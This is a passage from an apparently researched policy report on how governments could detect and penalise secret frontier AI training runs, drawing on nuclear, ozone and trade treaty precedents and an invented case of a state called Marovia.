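| 100 chips (0.1 MW) | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.1 | 16.5 |

At the faster rate, satellites could no longer guarantee detection after about two years. Governments could lower the legal limit to keep up, but the smaller violations would be even harder to find. The calculation doesn't account for better chips, which would shorten these times further. Epoch AI's figures imply that the newer chips in Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, already need about 15 percent less power per H100-equivalent than the 1 kilowatt assumed here.

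The threefold yearly gain is an estimate from past progress, and it may not continue. It could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research, or slow down under a treaty, because researchers need a lot of computing to test new methods. The right-hand column shows why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. If restrictions halved the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, satellites would stay useful for about five years instead of two.

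Governments would also have to check those restrictions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including ways to detect secret projects, monitor high-risk organisations and check how declared chips are used. Many ideas that reduce the need for computing fit in a short document, so inspectors would probably do better to watch the large experiments that test them.

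Distributed training could also help a cheat avoid detection, by splitting the work among sites that are each too small to attract attention. Developers normally put chips close together because the chips have to exchange so much data. An update for a model with a trillion weights is about 2 terabytes. At 25 gigabits a second, much faster than a home internet connection, it takes about 11 minutes to send, and training may need many thousands of updates. But researchers have found ways to exchange data less often and in smaller amounts, so distant sites can increasingly train a model together.

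Scher and colleagues' institute, MIRI, had to revise its draft treaty, which originally required registration only of clusters above a certain computing speed. A cheat could have linked many smaller clusters over the internet instead. The treaty already banned that, but inspectors who found one small cluster would have had trouble proving that it belonged to a larger operation. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that MIRI has added a limit on the chips' memory. The paper estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of cheating and forces the cheat to use five times as many sites.

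MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of places. That seems reasonable for a network of tiny clusters, but less so if a government links eight or ten medium-sized sites on its own military bases, where it controls the staff and visitors. MIRI's cost estimates also come from a simulation that extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

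Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably can't prevent a dangerous ability forever with a fixed compute limit. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can learn about a new danger and prepare defences before many others can produce it. If a new model could help someone design a virus, for example, governments could use the years before smaller developers caught up to develop vaccines and introduce checks on laboratories that make DNA to order. A treaty that gave governments five years would be very useful if they spent the time this way, because groups that no treaty binds would eventually be able to gain the same ability.

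## Penalties for a country found in breach

Inspectors can show that a country has broken an AI agreement, but other governments have to decide how to penalise it. They could stop selling it chips, shut its companies out of their markets, or threaten to sabotage its data centres. Most of these penalties would hurt a country that imports its technology. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other would probably be the only government with both the means and the motive to respond.

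### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a secret training run would be worth G to a government if it succeeded. If others detect the run early enough, they stop it, so the government gains nothing, and they impose a penalty that costs it L. With a chance p of timely detection, the government can expect to gain (1 − p) × G and lose p × L. Cheating does not pay once

p > G / (G + L)

If the penalty is as large as the gain, the chance of timely detection has to exceed 50 percent to deter a breach. If the penalty is only a fifth of the gain, the chance has to exceed about 83 percent. The higher figure is probably more realistic for a strict limit on training, because a government that expects a lasting lead in AI may think few penalties come close to its value.

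This assumes that detection always leads to action. If governments respond to only some of the breaches they detect, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response has to exceed the same threshold. Suppose L equals G. If governments respond 60 percent of the time, the chance of detection has to exceed 83 percent instead of 50. If they respond less than half the time, even perfect monitoring will not deter breaches.

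False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a country that expects to be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If the penalty equals the gain from undetected cheating, and a compliant country has a 10 percent chance of being penalized, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 50 to 55 percent.

The model also leaves out what a country might lose by keeping the agreement. A government that believes its rival is already cheating may expect to lose by complying, and will then accept a higher risk of getting caught. Leaders may also overestimate their ability to hide a breach, which would weaken deterrence because it depends on how likely they think detection is.

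### Do penalties matter?

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that most treaty breaches come from unclear rules, weak capacity or lack of time, and should be met with consultation and help. This view is now known as the managerial school. They thought a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, which depends on the interests it protects. That standard suits a duty to report AI incidents, since nine reports out of ten would still be useful, but it is poorly suited to a ban on a model capable of causing a catastrophe, because a single breach could defeat the ban's purpose.

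The enforcement school, led by Downs and colleagues, replies that governments mostly write treaties they can easily keep. The record doesn't include the demanding treaties that governments avoided because nobody could enforce them. It also doesn't include the breaches that a threat prevented, so a rarely used penalty may still deter countries.

The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which limits air pollution in Europe and North America, does not fit the managerial school's explanation of non-compliance well. Some members missed their targets even though the protocol's wording was clear and they had enough time to meet them, and countries with greater political capacity did not comply any better.

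An AI agreement would need both assistance and penalties, because some breaches would be accidental and others deliberate. A university that forgot to register a small cluster of chips needs a reminder and perhaps some help, whereas a defence ministry that hid 10,000 chips already understood the rule. The ministry will claim to be as confused as the university, so a treaty should set a short deadline for explanations.

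### What 224 studies found

Health researchers and lawyers made the broadest attempt to measure what treaties achieve, borrowing the methods doctors use to compare drug trials. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) collected quantitative studies of treaties with more than two members. One of the team explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and kept 224 studies. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and they covered 53 treaties.

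The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and torture, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which compares the size of an estimated effect with its uncertainty. This puts the results on one scale, but a small effect can get a high score if the estimate is precise.

Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few seemed to do harm. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies did worse than those from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), and effects tended to shrink as the number of negotiating countries grew.

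Outside trade and finance, enforcement through measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only design feature that the study linked to better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such link.

This is weaker support for penalties than it appears, because few of the treaties had enforcement mechanisms. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties and two of the five environmental ones had them. None of the other 28 did. The finding about enforcement outside trade and finance therefore rests on two environmental treaties, which may have done better for other reasons. The result on oversight is also weak evidence against AI inspections, since reading governments' reports on human rights is very different from counting chips.

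A more basic problem is that countries choose which treaties to join, which can badly mislead researchers trying to measure a treaty's effects. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) demonstrated this by adding WTO membership as a possible cause to 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies on subjects with little connection to trade, such as literacy and torture. By chance, membership should have looked significant in nine or ten of the analyses, but it did in about a third. Membership appeared to raise life expectancy by about 2 percent, and a treaty on trade in endangered species appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1 percent.

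The standard statistical corrections did not solve the problem. That casts doubt on one of the largest benefits in Hoffman and colleagues' review, a fall in child labour linked to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's forerunner. It casts less doubt on the poor results for other treaties, because Chaudoin and colleagues expect the bias to usually make treaties look more effective than they are. Human rights treaties may be an exception. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign them for the diplomatic rewards, which could make the treaties look harmful even if they are not.

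The review gives AI negotiators a reason to include penalties, but not a strong one. The nuclear cases show more clearly how a penalty can come too late or fail to last.

### North Korea: thirteen years from finding to sanctions

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and first let inspectors in during 1992. Their samples suggested that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

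In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States instead negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in October 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and again announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 10 January 2003.

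The UN Security Council adopted its first broad sanctions on North Korea on 14 October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. By then North Korea already had a nuclear device. In 2016 and 2017, after more tests, the Council banned most of its main exports and capped its oil imports. North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 80 percent in 2018, but it kept its nuclear weapons.

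Enforcement then weakened. In 2009 the Council had set up a panel of experts to report on who was breaking the sanctions, and it had to renew the panel every year. Russia, which was using North Korean weapons in Ukraine at the time, vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The experts stopped work at the end of April.

The sanctions remain in force because they do not need renewal, and the United States, Britain or France could veto any attempt to lift them. The monitoring ended because its mandate needed renewal and a veto blocked it. A Council resolution on AI should give its monitors an open-ended mandate, so that ending their work would take a new vote.

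In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the UN panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea. Its first report, in May 2025, described North Korean arms shipments to Russia. No one can veto the team's work, but it has no UN mandate, and its members other than the United States are all American allies or close partners, so countries that want to ignore its evidence can easily call it biased.

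### Iran: a penalty that worked for a while

The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, after years of undeclared nuclear work, and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December and tightened them until 2010. The heaviest pressure came from outside the UN. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it, and Iran's oil exports roughly halved.

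In July 2015, Iran reached a deal with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the EU. It agreed to cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98 percent, limit further enrichment and accept closer inspection. The other parties lifted many of their sanctions in January 2016. The deal is hard to explain without the sanctions, though the election of an Iranian president who had promised to negotiate also contributed.

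The negotiators also found a way around the veto. If any of the main parties complained that Iran had broken the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote, but Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to stop them.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the deal's limits. President Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Keeping to the limits no longer brought Iran the promised sanctions relief, and in 2019 it began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

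On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions, which took effect a month later. Russia and China called the restored sanctions legally void and refused to recognise them.

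At the end of February 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency still could not verify where Iran's enriched uranium was. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began a second, larger bombing campaign. The UN sanctions remain disputed. The snapback procedure, which avoids a Security Council veto, formally restored them but could not make two of Iran's major trading partners apply them.

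Iran's experience also gives other governments a reason to be wary of inspections. Iran lost its sanctions relief while inspectors were confirming that it was complying with the deal, and the 2025 attack began a day after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found it in breach of its obligations. A country considering an AI treaty may wonder whether inspectors' reports would protect it or help an attacker choose targets.

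### The penalties available for AI

Governments could impose at least five kinds of penalty on a country that broke an AI agreement. The table shows who controls each one and what they would lose by imposing it.

| Penalty | Who controls it | Cost to the punisher |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips or chipmaking equipment | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Lost sales, retaliation and a stronger rival chip industry |
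| No foreign cloud computing | Mainly American and Chinese companies and their governments | Lost customers, including some who only fear being next |
| No access to markets | Large importers, such as the EU | Products its own people use, and possibly a trade war |
| No technical cooperation | AI institutes and their governments | Contact with the country's experts |
| Sabotage | States with strong cyber or armed forces | Retaliation, possibly war |

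The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added their own limits on chipmaking equipment in 2023. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, as Hatz describes it, would have members coordinate similar restrictions to keep essential inputs from states that stayed out.

A ban on new chips works slowly because the country keeps the chips it has, so the ban would slow the next training run more than the current one. The country can also adapt. In January 2025, despite the American restrictions, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that it claimed rivalled leading systems at a fraction of the cost. Gomes takes this as evidence that chip controls alone can't prevent capable models. The controls may still have reduced the number of such models or delayed them.

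Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge in the spring of 2025, after the United States restricted a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. China answered American trade measures that year by restricting exports of rare earths, metals needed to make magnets, motors and weapons. A small country couldn't retaliate like that, and with no chip industry of its own, it would find a chip ban much harder to outlast.

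One penalty is to cut off a country's access to cloud computing. A cloud company can do this within hours, while a chip ban takes months or years to have an effect. China and the United States host 49 of the world's cloud regions with AI chips, and all other countries together host 52, according to figures that Gomes cites. A country without its own data centres would have few alternatives if both powers refused to serve it, though it might rent computing through a front company.

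The main drawback of cutting off cloud services is collateral damage. In July 2025, the EU placed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Such suspensions encourage other countries to build their own clouds, which weakens the penalty the next time it is used.

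Market bans affect companies directly. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and the service returned four weeks later after OpenAI changed its privacy information and controls. But Italy was asking for modest changes to a product. A government that sees a secret military model as essential to its security would probably let its companies lose foreign customers. Like the grey list for money laundering, market bans work best on countries whose economies depend on foreign trust.

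**Technical cooperation.** Governments can easily agree to suspend a country from joint tests or aid projects because they give up little by doing so. In 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board suspended 22 aid projects in Iran, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Excluding a country from AI cooperation could backfire. Other governments would lose contact with engineers who might have told them what was going on, and the country might stop sending incident warnings that everyone needs.

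### Sabotage as a deterrent

The most drastic penalty, sabotage, needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project before letting it gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could start with spying and quiet interference in a training run, then escalate through cyberattacks on power and cooling systems to missile strikes on data centres. If both sides expect this, neither should bid for dominance.

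For deterrence, sabotage has a large advantage over sanctions because it can cancel what a country gains by breaking the agreement. It also doesn't require a vote, so it could be used against a permanent member of the Security Council, which could veto UN sanctions.

However, a country that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project has to know when to strike. Uranium enrichment is measurable, but no instrument shows that a training run is about to produce superintelligence. Attacking too early might start a war over an ordinary commercial model, while attacking too late would leave copies of the weights elsewhere. Under the nuclear doctrine, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. It would have to sabotage an AI project before any such attack, based on secret intelligence that the other side could deny.

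Damage may also delay a program only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept expanding its enrichment program. Similarly, an AI developer with backup copies of a half-trained model could resume training at another site.

Another proposal in Hatz's review aims to deter sabotage rather than threaten it. Baum and colleagues suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. But the threats of sabotage and retaliation can't both be fully credible at once. If retaliation deters sabotage, a secret project is safer, and if sabotage remains a real threat, ordinary data centres are at risk too.

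Sabotage therefore seems better as a last resort than as routine enforcement. An agreement with inspectors could make it less dangerous by letting each side check an alarming report before acting on it.

### Trade bans and aid in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Starting in 1990, members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members, and a few years later they had to stop exporting them to non-members. A country outside the agreement would lose customers and supplies. This helped persuade South Korea to join, since its exports included cars and appliances that used CFCs.

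Trade bans alone did not win over the largest developing countries. China and India wanted help paying for substitutes, and both joined after rich members agreed in 1990 to create a fund. Poorer members also got ten extra years to meet the main limits. Two decades after the Montreal Protocol took effect, every UN member had joined and the world had phased out more than 99 percent of production and consumption of the chemicals, according to Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol*.

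In 1995, Russia admitted that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's January 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and made international aid depend on progress. Donors then helped to pay for closing the factories, and Russia stopped production at the end of 2000, nearly five years late. The managerial school can credit the aid and patience, and the enforcement school can credit the trade limits, but either approach would probably have worked less well alone.

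A later breach involved China, a stronger country. In May 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that all members should have stopped making by 2010. Air measurements showed that a large part of the increase came from eastern China. Other members asked questions but imposed no trade penalties. Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and emissions fell again by 2019. The government had little reason to protect the offenders, who were probably small firms making insulating foam.

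An AI treaty could copy the ozone treaty's combination of trade restrictions and aid by having members sell advanced chips only to each other and giving poorer members supervised computing in return. But the ozone treaty had two advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Industry was developing substitutes for CFCs, so giving them up cost less every year, whereas the reward for breaking an AI limit may grow. CFC emissions can also be detected by anyone who samples the air, but a secret training run leaves no such trace.

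### If the United States or China breaks the agreement

No UN body could impose a penalty on either country against its will. Either country would veto a binding Security Council measure against it, and an agency's inspectors could only report what they found. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto. The debate exposes the member to criticism, but the Assembly can't overrule the veto. In March 2022, after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, 141 countries voted in the Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw, but it did not.

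Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have some leverage over the United States because American AI companies rely on their suppliers. In theory they could do it great harm by withholding supplies, but they would be very unlikely to try because they depend on it for military protection. China's trading partners would also hesitate to punish it, for commercial reasons.

China and the United States would be left to enforce an AI treaty against each other. Under the Vienna Convention, if one country seriously breaches a two-country treaty, the other may suspend or end it. *Strong States' Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest* argues that countries are unlikely to end nuclear, environmental and human rights treaties in this way, because doing so would damage the stability and norms they wanted to protect. The same would be true of a treaty limiting AI, because if China broke the limit and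 the United States responded by ending the treaty, both countries would lose its protection.

Trade offers a more encouraging precedent. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them the next year. The EU prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, choosing products from politically important states. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003. The WTO's ruling entitled the injured side to retaliate by a limited amount, though the WTO itself had no power to punish the United States.

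In a comparable case from arms control, American satellites in 1983 found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The United States stayed in the treaty but refused to conclude a new one on long-range missiles until the radar came down. In 1989 Soviet leaders admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. American pressure worked without a court or a council whose decisions no country could veto. It took six years, but the delay did little harm because the unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage.

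For AI, the speed of discovery largely determines whether reciprocity can work. Suppose two countries have similar computing power and know the same methods, and a forbidden training run takes 100 days. If one starts secretly, and the other takes 30 days to detect the run and 10 more to begin its own, the second country will finish 40 days behind. A government might not risk the agreement for a 40-day lead, but it might if detection took two years. A country that wants its threat to be believable therefore needs to keep enough chips, staff and electricity ready to resume training.

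A country that responds to a dangerous training run with one of its own also harms itself. If both governments fear losing control of such a system, a second one adds to the danger, so a government considering a breach may doubt that its rival would carry out the threat. New tariffs or a halt to chip sales would avoid that problem. So would suspending one part of the agreement, such as a promise to share test results, while keeping the limit on training runs in place.

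The 2025 trade fight showed that the United States and China can hurt each other but find it hard to keep doing so. In April the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China raised its own to 125 percent and restricted rare earth exports. Both cut their tariffs sharply in May. After a second round of threats in October, they agreed to suspend many of the new measures for a year. A penalty for breaching an AI agreement wouldn't deter either country from a project worth years of advantage if it expected the other to drop the penalty within weeks.

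The two governments could make penalties more credible by agreeing on them in advance. They might borrow from the Iran deal, so that after a finding by inspectors, specified chip and trade restrictions would begin in 30 days unless the injured country agreed to stop them. The accused country could still refuse to cooperate, but it couldn't veto the other country's response. Both would have to sign without knowing which would be accused first, and each would probably demand strong evidence before the 30-day period could begin.

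## One suspected violation under each arrangement

Governments often have to act on a suspicion well before they have enough proof to justify a penalty. An invented case illustrates how long getting that proof could take. Marovia, a mid-sized state with a small chip industry, has joined an agreement whose members must announce any training run above 10^25 FLOP and let independent testers examine the model. Marovia has announced nothing, but a satellite photograph shows a row of cooling towers beside a new, fairly small building. Analysts think the building holds 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the reporting threshold in 29 days.

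The suspicion could be wrong. The building might be a cryptocurrency mine, or its chips might be used to answer users' questions or to train ten smaller models, each within the rules. Someone may also have forgotten to send the notice. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, so an agreement with this limit would produce many routine notices, and some would be late.

To give each arrangement its best chance, suppose the photograph appears on the day the run begins.

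### A complaint at the UN

Under a UN treaty without inspectors, another government, a company or a journalist would have to report the suspected violation. Any member could then ask for a meeting, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention can. Russia did this in June 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of developing germ weapons together. The members met in September and reached no consensus. Russia then complained to the Security Council and asked for an investigation, which the Council rejected on 2 November, with only Russia and China voting for it. Four months had passed without any investigator visiting a laboratory, though a stronger case might move faster, since most governments found this accusation unconvincing.

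The UN can also send experts if the suspected country agrees. In March 2013 Syria asked the UN to investigate a chemical attack near Aleppo, then argued for months about where else the team could go. The experts reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin hit the city's suburbs. Because the experts were already in the city, they were able to publish their report on that attack only 26 days later. Their mandate allowed them to establish that sarin had been used, but not to say who had used it.

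The Security Council would have to decide on a penalty. In Iran's case, that decision came more than ten months after the atomic agency's report. If Marovia's case took as long as the Russian complaint and the Iranian sanctions combined, the penalty would come after about 15 months, long enough for 15 such training runs.

The Council can act much faster. It imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. But nobody doubted that the invasion had happened, and no permanent member wanted to protect Iraq. Members would rarely agree like that over a photograph of cooling towers.

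### Questions from network partners

In a collaborative network, a British official could phone a Marovian colleague the same afternoon. If Marovia had forgotten the notice, the call might settle the matter within days, and testers could examine the model when it was ready. But Marovia would have no legal duty to answer, and no one could demand to see the building. Each government would have to decide for itself whether to believe Marovia's explanation.

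Two Russian cases show how widely response times can vary. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018, Britain gave Russia until the end of 13 March to explain. It declared Russia responsible the next day, and on 26 March, 22 days after the poisoning, more than 20 allied countries announced that they were expelling Russian diplomats. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack, and the EU took three years to impose sanctions.

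Britain had the poison in its own laboratory and the victims in its own hospital. Marovia's partners would have neither the model nor access to the chips, so their case would probably look more like NotPetya. A grey list like the one for money laundering would be even slower, because a country with poor grades usually gets about a year to improve before being listed.

### A request from inspectors

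An inspection agency could itself notice the building by comparing the photograph with Marovia's declarations and with records of chip deliveries. It could also demand an explanation and ask to go in. If the treaty copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadlines for challenge inspections, inspectors would be inside about six days after a request, including travel, though no member of the convention has ever tested those deadlines.

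Iran's 2015 nuclear deal allowed up to 24 days to resolve disputes about access to undeclared sites. Iran and the atomic agency had 14 days to agree on access, a commission of the parties had seven more to settle the matter, and Iran then had three to comply. That delay may be acceptable for uranium, which leaves traces, but it would be much riskier for a training run that lasts 29 days.

In practice, nuclear inspectors have often waited longer. Iran told the agency about its underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 21 September 2009, and inspectors entered five weeks later. In April 2008 the United States gave the agency evidence that a building Israel had bombed in Syria the previous September had housed a secret reactor. Inspectors visited in June and found particles of processed uranium, although Syria had already cleared the site. The agency's board found Syria in non-compliance three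 years later, but the Security Council imposed no penalty.

The delay matters more if suspicion arises partway through the run. Suppose it is equally likely to arise on any of the 29 days. Inspectors who need six days would then arrive before the run ends in about 79 percent of cases (23 ÷ 29). Those who need 24 days would arrive in time in only 17 percent of cases, and those who need five weeks would always arrive too late.

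Even if inspectors arrive in time, they may not be able to prove a violation. Marovia could pause the run, move the half-trained model elsewhere and claim that the chips had been serving customers. Inspectors would need records from the chips or the network to check that claim. If Marovia refused them entry, the board could treat the refusal as a breach, but doing so could take weeks. In 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance 51 days after the agency formally requested a special inspection.

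### How the times compare

The times in the table run from the first suspicion or formal request. The penalty times for the UN and the inspection regime include the ten months that the Security Council took in the case of Iran.

| | UN venue | Network | Inspection regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could notice** | Governments, companies, journalists | The same, plus members' AI institutes | The same, plus the agency |
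| **Who may demand an explanation** | Any member | Any member, but only informally | The agency, and Marovia must answer |
| **Who decides** | Members by consensus, then the Security Council | Each government for itself | The agency's board, by majority |
| **What follows** | Sanctions, if no permanent member objects | Diplomatic pressure, listing, lost cooperation | Orders to open or shut the site, then referral to the Council |
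| **Time to a first meeting, answer or visit** | About 2 months | Days | 6 days on paper, 5 weeks or more in practice |
| **Time to a decision** | About 4 months | 10 days to 8 months | 7 weeks to 3 years |
| **Time to a penalty** | About 15 months, but days in an open emergency | 3 weeks to 3 years | About a year, or never |
| **Could it act within 29 days?** | Only in an open emergency | Only with unusually clear evidence | Inspectors could enter, but a penalty would come too late |

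These few cases come from other fields, so they give a rough range rather than a forecast. They suggest that Marovia would probably finish its model before anyone penalised it. Late discovery would still be useful, because this agreement requires notice and testing instead of banning the model. Marovia could hand the finished model to testers and deal with any danger they found before releasing it. Under a ban, governments would have to find and destroy every copy.

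The easiest way to gain time is to start checking before the training run begins. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rushed to turn an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre in 2024, but by its own account the work still took 122 days. If an agreement required members to declare large data centres as well as training runs, an undeclared data centre would be a breach even before training began, and inspectors could ask about it during construction. That could add months to the 29 days, and it would help far more than speeding up a Security Council debate.

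### If Marovia imports all its chips

Exporters would know how many chips they had sold to Marovia. An agency could compare those sales with the chips in Marovia's declared data centres and notice, before the run started, that 10,000 were missing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments tracked every new chip into a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began.

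Export controls alone don't provide this information. Ansari notes that they assume governments can check who is using a chip after its sale and whether someone has diverted it through another country, but provide no way to do either.

The network would gain the most from this change. The few governments that control chips and chipmaking equipment could stop supplies without waiting for the UN. The United States restricted chip exports to Russia on the day of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many Western chips still reached Russia through other countries. Cutting off Marovia would threaten its next run rather than this one, but would still give it a good reason to admit inspectors. The UN route would change little, except that a country so dependent on suppliers might answer questions sooner.

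### If the suspect is the United States or China

The suspected country's veto would block a binding UN penalty. In a network, partners could publish their suspicions, but they would risk losing the cooperation of a country they need.

An inspection agency with a majority vote could still issue a finding. Under the consensus rule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the suspect could block a challenge inspection, so its rival would have to rely on the monitors already in place and its own intelligence.

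The run would also be harder to notice. If the United States has three-quarters of the 20.2 million frontier chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 10,000 chips are less than 0.1 percent of its stock, and an ordinary accounting error could be larger. The government could use part of a large declared site and mislabel the work, so it wouldn't need a secret building. American journalists or employees might expose such a run, but outsiders would probably find it harder to learn about one in China.

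### Dividing the work between institutions

Each arrangement handles some steps badly, so several researchers have proposed dividing the work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. Staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI co-wrote the paper with academics.

Their Commission on Frontier AI would help experts from many countries agree on the technology's opportunities and risks, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change. Before Marovia became a suspect, the Commission could help governments agree why a run of that size needed testing, but it could not find the run. It would also have less science to draw on than the climate panel, whose recent assessment used 14,000 papers. The UN's Scientific Panel already does a similar job.

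The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. It could therefore improve how investigators gather evidence and decide whether a breach occurred. But Ho and colleagues expect countries to find it harder to agree as monitoring becomes more intrusive, and warn that international standards tend to develop slowly. Marovia might never join, or the standard might already be out of date when it did.

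Two other institutions would offer support. A Frontier AI Collaborative would obtain or develop advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it. Marovia could lose that access as a penalty for breaking the rules. The penalty would matter only if Marovia valued the shared systems more than its secret one. Sharing powerful systems could also spread dangerous abilities. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to models, which could lead to better tests for Marovia's model. But companies might not grant enough access, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the developers that need them.

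Even together, these institutions would leave the heaviest penalties to governments. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could refuse AI imports from places that fail to meet the standards, much as they can refuse flights from countries with poor aviation safety.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops that idea more fully. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies and would work in three stages.

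1. The organisation sets minimum standards for national AI laws and for how well governments enforce them.
2. It checks each country's regulator and certifies the country if the regulator meets the standards.
3. Certified countries refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them chips.

In Trager and colleagues' example, developers would need a licence for models above 10^24 FLOP, and data centres would need one if they had more than 1,000 chips. Marovia's building would need a licence on both grounds. Its operator would have to report any customer training a frontier model, and Marovia's regulator would have to act on the report. If the regulator repeatedly failed to act, Marovia could lose its certificate and much of its AI trade.

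The design mainly fixes the last step, the penalty. Governments often hesitate to punish a trading partner because each hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues would make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with Marovia would risk its own certificate. Punishment would become the default, and governments would have to agree jointly to avoid it. But a few countries with large markets could leave and start a wider collapse. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods.

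Certification could be slow. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which rates other countries' aviation regulators, finished reviewing Mexico's in February 2021 and downgraded it in May. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but couldn't add new ones until September 2023. A similar process would not stop a training run in progress, though the threat of a downgrade might persuade Marovia to supervise its data centres properly beforehand.

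Detecting a secret run is still the weak point. National regulators would inspect the companies, so foreign officials wouldn't see their commercial secrets. That works if a Marovian company is hiding the run from its government, but if the government is behind the run, the regulator may be helping to hide it. Trager and colleagues also exclude military and intelligence systems, so Marovia could try to escape the rules by giving the building to its army.

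They reject sending violations to the Security Council because they consider that process highly politicised and too slow for AI. The invented case supports their concern about speed. But decisions about a country's certificate could become political too, since a board would have to decide whether to cut off an ally or a major customer.

### A small core and a wider forum

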